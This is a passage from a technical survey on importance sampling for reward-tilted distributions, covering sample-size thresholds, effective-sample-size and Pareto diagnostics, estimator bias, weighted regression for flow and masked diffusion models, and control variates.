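where P_λ is probability under the tilt. The proof splits the samples at a normalised weight of e^{L+u/2}. Samples above the cutoff are rare even under the tilt, so leaving them out costs little, and the second term covers that cost. Below the cutoff no weight is large, which keeps the variance of the average at or below e^{−u/2} times the mean square of f. The square root of this is the first term.

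If instead n = e^{L−u}, consider the easiest possible task, estimating the average of the constant 1. With known Z, the estimate is the average of the normalised weights, and it should be 1. For any δ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat 1_Z \ge 1 - \delta\big) \le e^{-u/2} + \frac{P_\lambda(\log\rho \le L - u/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

The cutoff is now e^{L−u/2}. Since the normalised weight has mean 1 under the base model, a single draw exceeds the cutoff with probability at most e^{−(L−u/2)}, and at least one of n draws exceeds it with probability at most e^{−u/2}. Nearly every batch therefore contains only samples below the cutoff, where the tilted distribution has little of its mass, and in those batches the average weight is far too small.

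The self-normalised estimator fails in a more misleading way. Let f be 1 for rewards at or below K′(λ) − u/(2λ), the same cutoff expressed as a reward, and 0 above it. Under a strong tilt, f̄ may be close to zero. Theorem 1.2 implies that, with probability at least 1 − e^{−u/2}, the batch contains no rewards above the cutoff, so the estimator returns exactly 1. A developer would then conclude that the tilted model produces only low rewards.

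The theorem is informative only if log ρ stays close to L under the tilt. Its standard deviation there is

$$S = \lambda\sqrt{K''(\lambda)}.$$

Theorem 3.1 applies Chebyshev's inequality to this spread. With n = e^{L+mS}, the average relative error of the estimate of Z is at most e^{−mS/4} + 4/m. With n = e^{L−mS}, the probability that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most e^{−mS/2} + 4/((1 − δ)m²). So the threshold for n is e^L only up to a factor exponential in S.

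### How sharp the threshold is

For normal rewards, L = λ²σ²/2 and S = λσ. The table compares the threshold with the relative variance of the weights. This variance is the number of samples at which the standard deviation of the estimate of Z equals Z. The middle column gives the average number of base samples needed to get one whose reward is above the tilted mean.

| λσ | e^L | Draws for one reward above the tilted mean | Relative variance of the weights |
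|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 44 | 54 |
| 3 | 90 | 741 | 8,102 |
| 5 | 268,000 | 3.5 million | 72 billion |

At λσ = 3 the KL threshold is 90 samples and the variance criterion gives about 8,100. In practice 90 samples are too few, because half of the tilted distribution lies more than three standard deviations above the base mean, and 89 per cent of batches of 90 contain no sample from that region. In those batches the estimate of Z is, on average, half the true value. S is 3 here, so the theorem allows the required number of samples to differ from the KL threshold by a factor of e³, or about 20, or more.

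The guarantee above the threshold is also weak at this tilt. With exact normal tail probabilities, Theorem 1.1 needs about 5 million samples to bring its bound on the relative error of Z down to 0.43. The elementary bound, the square root of the relative variance divided by n, reaches the same value with about 44,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to optimise their error bounds, so the number of samples needed is below 5 million, though above 90.

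The threshold is more useful for strong tilts when the reward is a sum of many independent parts. With d parts, L grows in proportion to d but S only in proportion to √d, so the uncertainty becomes small relative to L. Chatterjee and Diaconis work this out for the number of successes in d independent trials. Suppose the tilt raises the success rate of each trial from 0.5 to 0.7, which takes λ = log(7/3), or about 0.85. For d = 100, e^L is about 3,700 and the variance criterion gives about 2.8 million. The tilted mean is 70 successes, and about one in 25,000 base samples has at least that many. For d = 1,000, the two criteria give about e^82 and e^148, both far more samples than anyone could draw.

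They agree completely for a pass-or-fail reward in the limit of a very strong tilt, where only successes count and their weights are equal. S is then zero, so the threshold is sharp. Li and colleagues study the equivalent problem of estimating a rare event's probability by direct sampling, and find that the threshold is one divided by that probability. The relative error is small with a constant factor more samples than this, but with a constant factor fewer, the estimate is very likely to be far below the truth.

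### Which averages need the larger number

The KL and variance criteria concern different averages. Sanz-Alonso shows this with an argument that uses almost no probability theory. For any weighting of n samples, the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is at most log n, and their chi-squared divergence is at most n − 1. If the tilt's divergence from the base model exceeds the corresponding bound, n samples cannot represent it.

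The same limit applies to soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n base samples and keeps one with probability proportional to its weight. Because the output is one of n draws, no sample can be more than n times as likely as under the base model. The output distribution's KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most log n, so the method cannot reproduce p_λ with fewer than e^L draws. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also bounds this divergence, without assuming that rewards have a maximum.

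In Sanz-Alonso's theorem, if n is below a number close to e^L, then either the average normalised weight is too high by more than a chosen tolerance or the estimated mean of log ρ is wrong by more than a second tolerance. If n is below a number close to 1 + χ², the same holds with the mean of ρ in place of the mean of log ρ. The theorem gives each failure a probability of at least one half, but the proof shows that it is certain. For a reward tilt, log ρ is the reward up to scale and shift, and ρ is proportional to e^{λr}. So e^L is roughly the minimum number of samples for estimating the mean reward, and the much larger chi-squared number is roughly the minimum for estimating an average that the highest rewards dominate. At λσ = 3, with both tolerances at 0.1, the minimum is 50 samples for the mean reward and about 6,700, using the exact chi-squared divergence, for the average that the highest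 rewards dominate. The theorem assumes that Z is known.

Estimating the probability of a rare kind of output under the tilted model to within a small relative error also takes more samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that L must be replaced by the KL divergence from the base model to the tilt restricted to that kind of output. If the output is unrelated to the reward and has probability one in a thousand, this adds log 1,000 to L and multiplies the threshold by 1,000. At λσ = 3, the threshold rises from 90 to 90,000, but the ESS does not change. Elvira and colleagues give the extreme case, in which target and base are the same distribution. Every weight is 1 and the ESS is n, yet the relative error in the probability of a far tail grows without limit as the tail gets rarer.

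The KL threshold can be finite even when the chi-squared divergence is infinite, so it applies in cases where the variance criterion does not. Li and colleagues take samples from a normal distribution with variance 1/2 and reweight them to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds some level. The chi-squared divergence is infinite here, but for a level of 2 the KL divergence is 6.3 nats, which gives a threshold of about 550 samples. Direct sampling would need only about 44, so the narrower distribution was a bad choice. The KL error bound also shrinks only like n^{−1/4}, more slowly than the usual n^{−1/2}, and its sharpness again depends on the variance of the log weights.

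Sanz-Alonso proposes a version of the ESS for such cases, defined as n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. (The published formula has a stray factor of 1/n in the exponent.) For the four samples it gives 2.6 at λ = 1 and 1.6 at λ = 2, compared with 2.1 and 1.3 for the usual ESS. It is less sensitive to the largest weights, which makes it more stable but slower to show when a few samples dominate.

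### Checking a batch of weights

In practice K(λ) is unknown, so a developer has to judge from the sampled weights whether n is large enough. A common approach is to estimate the variance of the average from the same samples and stop sampling when that estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested this on the 100 trials described above, reweighting Binomial(100, 0.5) to Binomial(100, 0.7) with up to a million samples. They estimated the average of the constant 1, so they knew the correct answer was 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

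A base sample with 50 successes has a normalised weight of 0.00016, while one with 70 has a weight of about 3,700. A batch with no samples near 70 successes has an average weight far below 1 and even smaller squared weights, so the estimated variance is small because the estimated mean weight is too small.

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that this happens in general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, however far apart the two distributions are. The bound on that sample size is impractically large, about 10^303 for ε = 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle.

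Does the objection apply to the ESS? Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalised diagnostics have similar problems, but they have no proof. For the constant function, their estimated variance equals

$$\big(\hat 1_Z\big)^2\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}} - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

and the ESS leaves out the factor in front, which is the one that misleads. In the binomial example a batch of 1,000 typically has an ESS of around five or ten, which is a clear warning. So the ESS does better than the raw variance here, although it can fail in other ways.

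Their own proposal is the expected share of the largest weight,

$$q_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right],$$

with a threshold such as 0.01. Estimating it requires several batches of size n; they used 500 for each n in the binomial test. There q_n was stable and correctly flagged the small samples. The idea behind it is that below the KL threshold, the tilt favours rewards beyond anything in the batch, so the weight piles up on the best samples drawn and the largest weight is comparable to the sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that q_n must be small once the estimate of Z is accurate. The converse, which a user would need, they prove only for large systems in which the mean reward changes smoothly with λ, and then only in terms of rates.

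The largest share of the total weight in a batch always lies between 1/ESS and 1/√ESS. A share below 0.01 implies an ESS above 100, and an ESS above 10,000 guarantees a share below 0.01. So if a batch makes one of these measures badly misleading, the other is misleading too.

### Fitting the tail of the weights

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses more of the information in the large weights. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest weights in the batch (300 of them if n is 10,000). The distribution's shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is. For positive k, only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite when k is 0.5 or more. The method then replaces the large weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest observed weight.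 This adds some bias and removes much of the noise.

The estimate of k also serves as a diagnostic. Vehtari and colleagues recommend distrusting the result if it exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀ n or 0.7, whichever is smaller. The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000. Equivalently, n should be at least

$$10^{1/(1-k)},$$

which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,150 for k = 0.7 and ten billion for k = 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples instead of the usual four. Beyond that, bias dominates and standard errors stop being trustworthy.

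When rewards are exponentially distributed, this rule can be checked by hand, because the probability that a weight exceeds y is y^{−1/λ}, an exact Pareto tail with k = λ. The rule's sample size, 10^{1/(1−λ)}, is then exactly the number of base samples needed, on average, to get one above the 90th percentile of the tilted rewards. The KL threshold is much lower. At λ = 0.9 it is about 810, while the rule gives ten billion, and a batch of 810 contains on average less than one sample above even the median of the tilted rewards. Here S grows as fast as L, so the threshold never becomes sharp. Vehtari and colleagues show that the logarithms of the two sample sizes grow at the same rate as k approaches 1, but the logarithms can still differ by a constant factor, which allows a gap this large between the sample sizes themselves.

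Their first experiment uses this same tilt, with λ between 0.23 and 0.9. Smoothing always had a lower error than plain weighting. It also beat the simpler remedy of capping every weight at √n times the mean weight, except at λ = 0.5 with intermediate sample sizes, where capping did slightly better.

Such checks are needed even when the weights have an upper limit. In another experiment they drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution and reweighted them to a normal one, in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights always had an upper limit, so their variance was finite. But in 1,024 dimensions the limit was around 10^77, far above any weight in the batch. By 128 dimensions only a few samples had non-negligible weight, and by 512 the error was shrinking only at about n^{−1/4}. The estimated k had risen well above 0.7, correctly indicating the problem, although the true k was negative.

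### When the best samples are missing

All of these diagnostics are computed only from samples that the base model has produced. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own q_n, which can be restated as a reward tilt. In the earlier problem, the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, and a tilt of λ = 13.8 raises the success rate to about one half. If we draw batches of 1,000 samples, 99.9 per cent of them contain no success, so all the weights in such a batch are equal. The ESS is then 1,000, the largest share is 0.001, and the estimated success rate is zero. Averaged over all batches, q_n is only about 0.002. The large-sample formula n/M(λ) gives an ESS of 0.004.

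If one of the 1,000 samples is a success, the ESS drops from 1,000 to about 1.002 and the estimated success rate jumps from 0 to 0.999. Both estimates are off by about a half, but only the second batch has a low ESS to signal a problem. The ESS can therefore fall just when the sampler first draws a success. *Efficient and Unbiased Sampling from Boltzmann Distributions via Variance-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a milder drop for a small physical system. When its sampler was tuned to minimise the KL divergence, the ESS of the sampler's own draws declined as their number grew, which the paper attributes to heavy tails and poor coverage. Tuning to minimise the variance of the weights kept the ESS high and stable.

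This failure can also occur when the weights are unequal. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samplers that reach the event of interest often, always with moderate weights, and still seriously underestimate its probability while the sample variance looks fine. Fitting the tail doesn't help either, because the missing samples are not in the fitted tail. Vehtari and colleagues concede that their diagnostic would fail on the counterexample, but call such cases artificial and say they have not met one in practice except with very few samples. That may be true of the statistical models they work with, but such cases are quite ordinary when the reward checks whether an answer to a hard problem is correct.

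A high ESS shows that the samples drawn so far have similar weights. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much a sample outside the batch could weigh, and if the reward has a known maximum, one can put a number on this. A region that n draws have all missed probably has a base probability below 3/n, since a region of that size would escape only about 5 per cent of batches. Its tilted mass, relative to the mass already seen, is then at most

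$$\frac{3}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda r_{\max}}}{\bar w},$$

where w̄ is the average weight in the batch. For a pass-or-fail reward at λ = 3, a batch of 1,000 failures gives 0.06, so the tilted success rate is probably below 6 per cent and the high ESS can be believed. At λ = 13.8 the same batch gives about 3,000, and the ESS of 1,000 says nothing about whether the tilted model would succeed.

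## Training on a tilted distribution by weighted regression

The earlier estimates were single averages over a whole batch, such as the mean reward under the tilt. Weighted regression uses the weights in the same way, but the network has to learn a separate average for every input it may receive, and most inputs occur only once in training.

### The tilted average at each input

Training draws a clean sample x from the base model, adds noise to get the network's input x_t, and computes a target T from x and the noise. For a flow model, T is the velocity x − z, where z is the noise. For a masked language model, T is a vector with a 1 at the true token and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary training brings the network's output close to the conditional mean E_p[T | x_t]. A model of the tilted distribution should output the same conditional mean, but with x drawn from p_λ.

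The noise does not depend on the tilt. The probability of a clean sample together with its noise therefore changes only by the factor w(x)/Z. This holds for every pair that produces the input x_t, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[T \mid x_t] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[wT \mid x_t]/Z}{\mathbb{E}_p[w \mid x_t]/Z} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[wT \mid x_t]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w \mid x_t]}.$$

This is the conditional Esscher identity. Potaptchik and colleagues prove it for flow models by tracking how the density of noised samples changes over time, and Chen and colleagues use the shorter argument above. The identity also holds for a partial step, where samples from p_a with weights e^{hr(x)} give the conditional mean at tilt a + h.

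For example, suppose x_t could have come from either of two clean samples with equal probability. One has reward 0 and target −1, and the other has reward 1 and target +1. The base model should output 0. At λ = 2 the weights are 1 and 7.39, so the tilted model should output (7.39 − 1)/(7.39 + 1), or 0.76.

The tilt changes the network's output mainly at inputs with a lot of noise. When x_t is almost clean, it nearly determines x, so the weight is nearly constant given x_t and the ratio is close to the base model's output. When x_t is pure noise, it carries no information about x, and the best velocity is the tilted distribution's mean minus z.

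Many diffusion models instead learn the score, the gradient of the log density of noised samples. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025) show in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* that the tilted score is the base score plus the gradient of log E_p[w | x_t]. The expectation in this added term is the denominator of the identity, and Denker and colleagues describe computing the term directly as generally intractable.

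### Why the ratio is hard to estimate

Noising takes little compute, so a training program can make many noised inputs from one clean sample. Getting several clean samples for the same x_t takes much more, because the program would have to restart generation from x_t several times and score every result. Training therefore usually has one clean sample per input. With one sample, the weight cancels from the ratio (wT/w = T), so a network trained on these ratios would learn the base model again. In the example above, it would learn 0 instead of 0.76. With two clean samples per input, the ratios would average 0.38, because half the time both samples are the same and the weights have no effect.

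This is an extreme case of the bias of the self-normalised estimator. For larger n, the bias comes from expanding the ratio to second order. An appendix of *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025) derives the leading term, which in the present notation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f_{SN}] - \bar f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{w^2}{Z^2}\,(\bar f - f)\right] = -\frac{M(\lambda)}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{2\lambda}}[f] - \bar f\Big).$$

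The estimate is too low on average for quantities that doubling the tilt would raise, such as the reward. For a normally distributed reward at λσ = 1 and n = 100, the bias is about −0.027σ and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.23σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the leading term of the bias is at most 1/√ESS times the standard deviation in size, where ESS takes its large-sample value, n/M(λ).

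*Large Language Bayes* (2025) shows that if f never differs from f̄ by more than δ, the large-sample variance is at most δ²M(λ)/n. The same assumption bounds the leading bias by δM(λ)/n.

The bias usually matters little for a single estimate. It matters more in training, because averaging over thousands of batches reduces the noise but not the bias. In the example with 100 samples, the bias becomes the larger error after about 74 batches. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) lists self-normalised importance sampling as an example of a biased gradient whose bias and mean squared error both shrink like 1/n.

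The logarithm of an average weight is biased as well. Let Ẑ be the mean of n weights. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) uses Jensen's inequality to show that log Ẑ is too low on average, and also that it exceeds log Z by more than b with probability at most e^{−b}. Large errors are therefore nearly always underestimates. Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues (2025), in *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, quote the leading term from earlier work:

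$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat Z] \approx \log Z - \frac{\chi^2(p_\lambda\,\|\,p)}{2n}.$$

The derivative of log Ẑ with respect to λ is the self-normalised estimate of the mean reward, so the bias of that estimate is the derivative of the bias of log Ẑ.

Both formulas need a large n and light tails. One derivation that Cherief-Abdellatif and colleagues cite assumes that the weights have a finite sixth moment, which for exponentially distributed rewards means λ < 1/6. For normal rewards, all moments of the weights are finite, but at λσ = 3 and n = 1,000 the formula gives a bias of −4.05, and the next term in the expansion is above 100,000. The true bias in that case must lie between −4.5, which is the bias for a single sample, and 0.

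A network that has to learn log E_p[w | x_t] usually has only one sample of x for each x_t. The logarithm of that sample's weight is λr(x), so a network trained to predict it learns λE_p[r | x_t]. For a weak tilt, this is too low by about λ²/2 times the variance of the reward given x_t. The error is largest at noisy inputs, where the reward is least certain and the tilt changes the output most.

### Normalising within a group

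Many training programs draw k samples for each prompt and divide each weight by the sum over the group. This keeps a prompt with unusually high rewards from dominating the batch, and no sample can have more than the whole weight of its group. But it also changes the distribution that the network learns. Averaged over the other members of the group, and multiplied by k for convenience, the weight of a sample x is

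$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k\,w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_k)}\right].$$

At k = 1 the weight equals 1 for every sample, so training reproduces the base model whatever the reward. As λ grows with k fixed, the weight concentrates on the best sample in each group, and the network learns to imitate the best of k base samples. At finite λ, it learns the output distribution of soft best-of-k sampling, whose KL divergence from the base model is at most log k.

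The limit matters at ordinary group sizes. Suppose a pass-or-fail reward has a success rate of 0.1 and each group has 8 samples. However large λ is, the learned success rate cannot exceed the probability that a group contains a success, which is 57 per cent. The true tilt has a success rate of 94 per cent at λ = 5, and matching that rate would require groups of at least 28 samples. For a normally distributed reward, the best of 8 samples is on average only 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

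*Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2024) bounds the error from replacing a self-normalised average with the value at the sample of largest weight. This replacement can be nearly exact in high dimensions. *TFTF* (2026), which corrects the output of flow models by importance sampling, describes K weighted samples in high dimensions as effectively equivalent to one and concludes that direct reweighting is not usable there.

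The bias arises because each sample's weight is divided by a sum that includes that weight. If the divisor is instead the average weight of the other k − 1 samples, it is independent of x. On average it then multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same constant, so the learned distribution is the correct tilt. However, the weights are no longer capped, so they again have all the noise of the original weights.

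### Removing the denominator

There is a way to avoid estimating the ratio at all. Let f(x_t) be the network's output. Multiplying the conditional Esscher identity by its denominator shows that f(x_t) is correct exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,(f(x_t) - T) \mid x_t\big] = 0.$$

For a single clean sample, w(f(x_t) − T) is an unbiased estimate of the left side. In the two-sample example, an output of 0.76 gives errors of 1.76 and −0.24, which cancel when multiplied by their weights, 1 and 7.39.

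This condition is also what one gets by differentiating a weighted squared error and setting the result to zero. The resulting method is weighted regression, in which the program computes the usual loss for each sample and multiplies it by w. For a flow model the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_p\Big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\,\big\|f(x_t) - (x - z)\big\|^2\Big]\,dt,$$

which Potaptchik and colleagues call weighted flow matching. A masked language model uses the weighted cross-entropy instead. Neither loss requires gradients of the reward.

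The method works for a whole family of losses. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function Φ and define

$$D(y\,\|\,f) = \Phi(y) - \Phi(f) - \langle\nabla\Phi(f),\, y - f\rangle.$$

This is a Bregman divergence, the gap at y between Φ and its tangent plane at f. It is zero when y = f and positive otherwise. Φ(y) = ‖y‖² gives the squared error, and the negative entropy gives the KL divergence, which equals the cross-entropy when the target is one-hot.

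Let f\* be the correct output at x_t. Writing out the definitions and cancelling terms gives

$$D(T\,\|\,f) = D(T\,\|\,f^*) + D(f^*\,\|\,f) + \langle\nabla\Phi(f^*) - \nabla\Phi(f),\, T - f^*\rangle.$$

Now multiply by w and average over the clean samples that could have produced x_t. The last term disappears, because E_p[w(T − f\*) | x_t] = 0 and the gradients do not depend on the sample. The result is

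$$\mathbb{E}_p[w\,D(T\,\|\,f) \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,D(T\,\|\,f^*) \mid x_t] + \mathbb{E}_p[w \mid x_t]\;D(f^*\,\|\,f).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on f, and the second is positive unless f = f\*, so f\* is the unique minimiser. Chen and colleagues prove the same lemma by setting the gradient to zero. Their proof assumes the loss is convex in the network's output, which is not true of every Bregman divergence. The argument above holds without this assumption.

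Averaging over all inputs turns the second term into Z times the mean of D(f\*‖f) under the tilted distribution. A network too small to represent f\* exactly therefore has the same best approximation to f\* as it would if trained on samples from p_λ. For masked models, Chen and colleagues also prove that the excess loss divided by Z is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the trained model to the tilted distribution.

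Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, state that training a flow model on the weighted loss leads to the distribution proportional to w(x)p(x), for any non-negative weight w whose mean is positive and finite. Sampling from the new model and training with the same weight again leads to a distribution proportional to w(x)²p(x). Denker and colleagues instead turn the weights into acceptance probabilities and train on the accepted samples with the ordinary, unweighted loss, over several rounds.

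### A correct loss with noisy gradients

The variance of the weights does not affect the minimiser of the weighted loss, so the lemma holds however large M(λ) is. But training follows gradients computed from finite batches, and the noise in those gradients depends on M(λ).

For the squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is 2w(f(x_t) − T). Dividing by Z makes it comparable with the gradient from true tilted samples. At the correct answer both gradients have mean zero, and the ratio of their variances is

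$$M(\lambda)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{2\lambda}}\|T - f^*(x_t)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}\|T - f^*(x_t)\|^2}.$$

If the size of the errors T − f\* depends little on the reward, the second factor is close to 1, and weighted training needs about M(λ) times as many samples for the same gradient noise. For normally distributed rewards with λσ = 3, M(λ) is about 8,100. The noise remains even when the network has learned f\*, because individual targets still differ from their mean. Subtracting a quantity with a known mean can remove part of this noise.

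At nearly clean inputs, the weights add gradient noise with almost no benefit. The best prediction under the tilted distribution is almost the same there as the base model's, so the weights hardly move the minimiser, but they still multiply the gradients of different samples by very different factors.

The unbiasedness also depends on a steady supply of fresh samples. Suppose the program instead stores n clean samples and trains on them for a long time with new noise at each step, as Chen and colleagues do between refreshes of their buffer. For a sufficiently flexible network, the minimiser of the squared error on the stored samples is

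$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g(x_t \mid x_i)\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid x_i, x_t]}{\sum_i w_i\,g(x_t \mid x_i)},$$

where g(x_t | x_i) is the probability density of getting x_t by noising x_i. This is a self-normalised average again, and its bias is back. Adding new noise to old samples produces many inputs but no new weights. If the stored samples have an ESS of 3, a network that fits them perfectly will mostly generate copies of about three samples. A real network generalises to some extent, and the program may stop training early, so this is the worst case. It does show how noisy weights can cause a loss of diversity, even though the exact loss would preserve it.

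### What happens in experiments

The clearest reported failure is in *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Guo and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model to sample from an Ising model, a 24 × 24 grid of spins that are each +1 or −1 and tend to agree with their neighbours. At the low temperature they chose (an inverse temperature of 0.6), nearly all spins agree, and the all-plus and all-minus states are equally likely. When trained with the full weights, the model quickly collapsed onto one of the two states. They left this method out of their results table because it could not learn the distribution.

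The KL divergence from the uniform distribution over grids to the target is about 360 nats, so the threshold from the previous section is about e^360 draws, far too many to reweight uniform samples directly. The program instead draws samples from the network as it trains and corrects for this in the weights. This brings the samples closer to the target, but it also creates a feedback loop, because once most samples are in one state, the next batch contains few or none from the other. A fixed base model has no such loop, so the collapse doesn't show the effect of noisy weights alone.

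Another detail of the same work suggests that the distance matters more than the use of full weights. For their final results at an inverse temperature of 0.6, Guo and colleagues started from a network already trained at 0.44 and applied the full weights at once, which worked. Across the lattice problems, their method did much better than LEAPS, a competing learned sampler.

They also varied the strength of the weights directly, on a mixture of ten heavy-tailed clusters in 50 dimensions, by raising each weight to a power γ. This has the same effect as multiplying the tilt by γ. With γ = 1 or γ = 0.5, the samples collapsed onto some of the clusters within the first few rounds. With γ = 0.1, the samples still covered all ten clusters.

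Chen and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model that could already solve a 41 × 41 maze, giving a higher reward to paths that stay away from the centre. With tilt steps of h = 7.5, the model collapsed onto a few nearly identical paths. With h = 2.5, it kept its diversity when they also subtracted a known mean, but collapsed with plain weighting. All settings used the same amount of computation, so the larger step did not fail for lack of training.

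But large weights don't always make training unstable. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried h = 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, again with equal computation, and saw no instability from the weights. The best result came from h = 6, where a success weighs about 400 times as much as a failure if the reward is 1 or 0. They subtracted a known mean in these runs, but with weights this large, that changes a successful sample's gradient only slightly.

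The distribution of rewards probably explains the difference. The untuned model solves about 17 per cent of the puzzles. If the reward is close to pass-or-fail and the success rate during training is similar, M(h) cannot exceed about 6, however large h is. Steps of 6 and 12 then have nearly the same target. The success rate is about 99 per cent under the first and almost 100 per cent under the second. The maze reward is graded by distance from the centre, so a stronger tilt can keep moving weight from good paths to better ones.

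Potaptchik and colleagues warn that a large h may make the weighted ratio impractical. They also measured how the final ESS depends on h in simulations of 13 interacting particles, but they used a loss that subtracts a known mean, so the comparison does not test plain weighting. The published failures support the warning for very distant targets and for graded rewards. However, none of those experiments measured the gradient noise at several values of λ with a fixed base model, which would directly test the factor M(λ).

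## Control variates for weighted training

A control variate is a quantity that has a known mean and is correlated with the quantity being estimated, so its deviation from that mean indicates part of the estimation error. In weighted regression, a control variate can remove part of the gradient noise without changing what the network learns.

Suppose we want the mean of F, and G is another quantity computed from the same sample, with a known mean. Replace F by

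$$F_c = F - c\,(G - \mathbb{E}[G]).$$

The bracket averages to zero, so F_c has the same mean as F for any number c. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F_c) = \mathrm{Var}(F) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(F, G) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

This is a parabola in c, and it is lowest at

$$c^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(F_{c^*}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

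and ρ is the correlation between F and G. PyApprox's *Control Variate Monte Carlo*, a tutorial for a statistics library, derives both formulas. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so any c between 0 and 2c\* lowers the variance. A coefficient beyond 2c\* makes the estimate noisier than it was without a control variate.

If we know that the four equally likely rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example have mean 1.5, we can use the reward as a control variate when estimating the normaliser Z. At λ = 1 the correlation between weight and reward is 0.93, so the control variate leaves 14 per cent of the variance. At λ = 2 it leaves 29 per cent. For a normally distributed reward it leaves 42 per cent at λσ = 1 and 93 per cent at λσ = 2. It helps less as the tilt grows because the weight is an exponential function of the reward, and a straight line approximates an exponential well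 only over a short range.

In practice c\* has to be estimated too. If it is estimated from the same samples, the resulting estimate of F's mean is the value of the least-squares regression line of F on G at the true mean of G. This adds a small bias that shrinks as the batch grows.

### Baselines in policy gradient methods

Reinforcement learning has long used this device under another name. Suppose a program adjusts the parameters θ of a model q_θ to raise its expected reward. The policy gradient formula is

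$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[r(x)\,s(x)], \qquad s(x) = \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x).$$

The vector s(x) is the change in parameters that most quickly makes x more likely. Its mean is zero, because

$$\sum_x q_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x q_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

So s(x) can serve as G. Subtracting b times s(x) turns the estimator into (r(x) − b)s(x), and b is what reinforcement learning researchers call the baseline. If we add up the variance over all parameters, the best constant is

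$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[r\,\|s\|^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[\|s\|^2]},$$

which is again a covariance divided by a variance. It is an average reward in which samples with long gradients count for more. Most programs use the plain average reward, which is optimal when the length of s(x) is unrelated to the reward.

If rewards average 100 with a standard deviation of 1, and s(x) is nearly unrelated to them, subtracting the average as a baseline cuts the variance by a factor of about 10,000. Without a baseline, the program raises the probability of every sample it draws, good or bad, and relies on averaging to cancel most of these increases.

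The mean of s(x) is zero for each prompt separately, so the baseline can differ between prompts. A common choice is the average reward of the other samples drawn for the same prompt. If the average instead covers all k samples for the prompt, including the sample's own reward, the expected gradient is multiplied by 1 − 1/k, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.

### The frozen model as a control variate

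A control variate for weighted regression needs a quantity whose mean is known at every input x_t. *Reverse Flow Matching* (2026) builds such quantities for flow models that choose actions in reinforcement learning. It uses Stein operators, which turn the gradient of a log density into functions that average to zero. Tilt Matching, the method of Potaptchik and colleagues, uses a simpler quantity because the current model already provides a known mean.

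Suppose training has reached tilt a and the next step has size h. Freeze the current model and call its output b_a(x_t). If earlier training succeeded, this output is the conditional mean of the target T when clean samples come from p_a. The new network f should learn b_{a+h}(x_t), the conditional mean at the next tilt. For one sample with weight w = e^{hr(x)}, the gradient of the weighted squared error with respect to the output is w(f − T), leaving out a factor of 2. Given x_t, the difference T − b_a(x_t) averages to zero, so the program can add any multiple of it:

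$$g_c = w\,(f - T) + c(x_t)\,(T - b_a) = c(x_t)\,(f - b_a) + \big(w - c(x_t)\big)(f - T).$$

The coefficient may depend on x_t, though not on which clean sample produced it. By the conditional Esscher identity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[g_c \mid x_t] = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w \mid x_t]\,\big(f - b_{a+h}\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so every member of the family has the same expected gradient and the same solution, b_{a+h}. Setting c = 0 gives weighted flow matching, and c = 1 gives what Potaptchik and colleagues call Implicit Tilt Matching.

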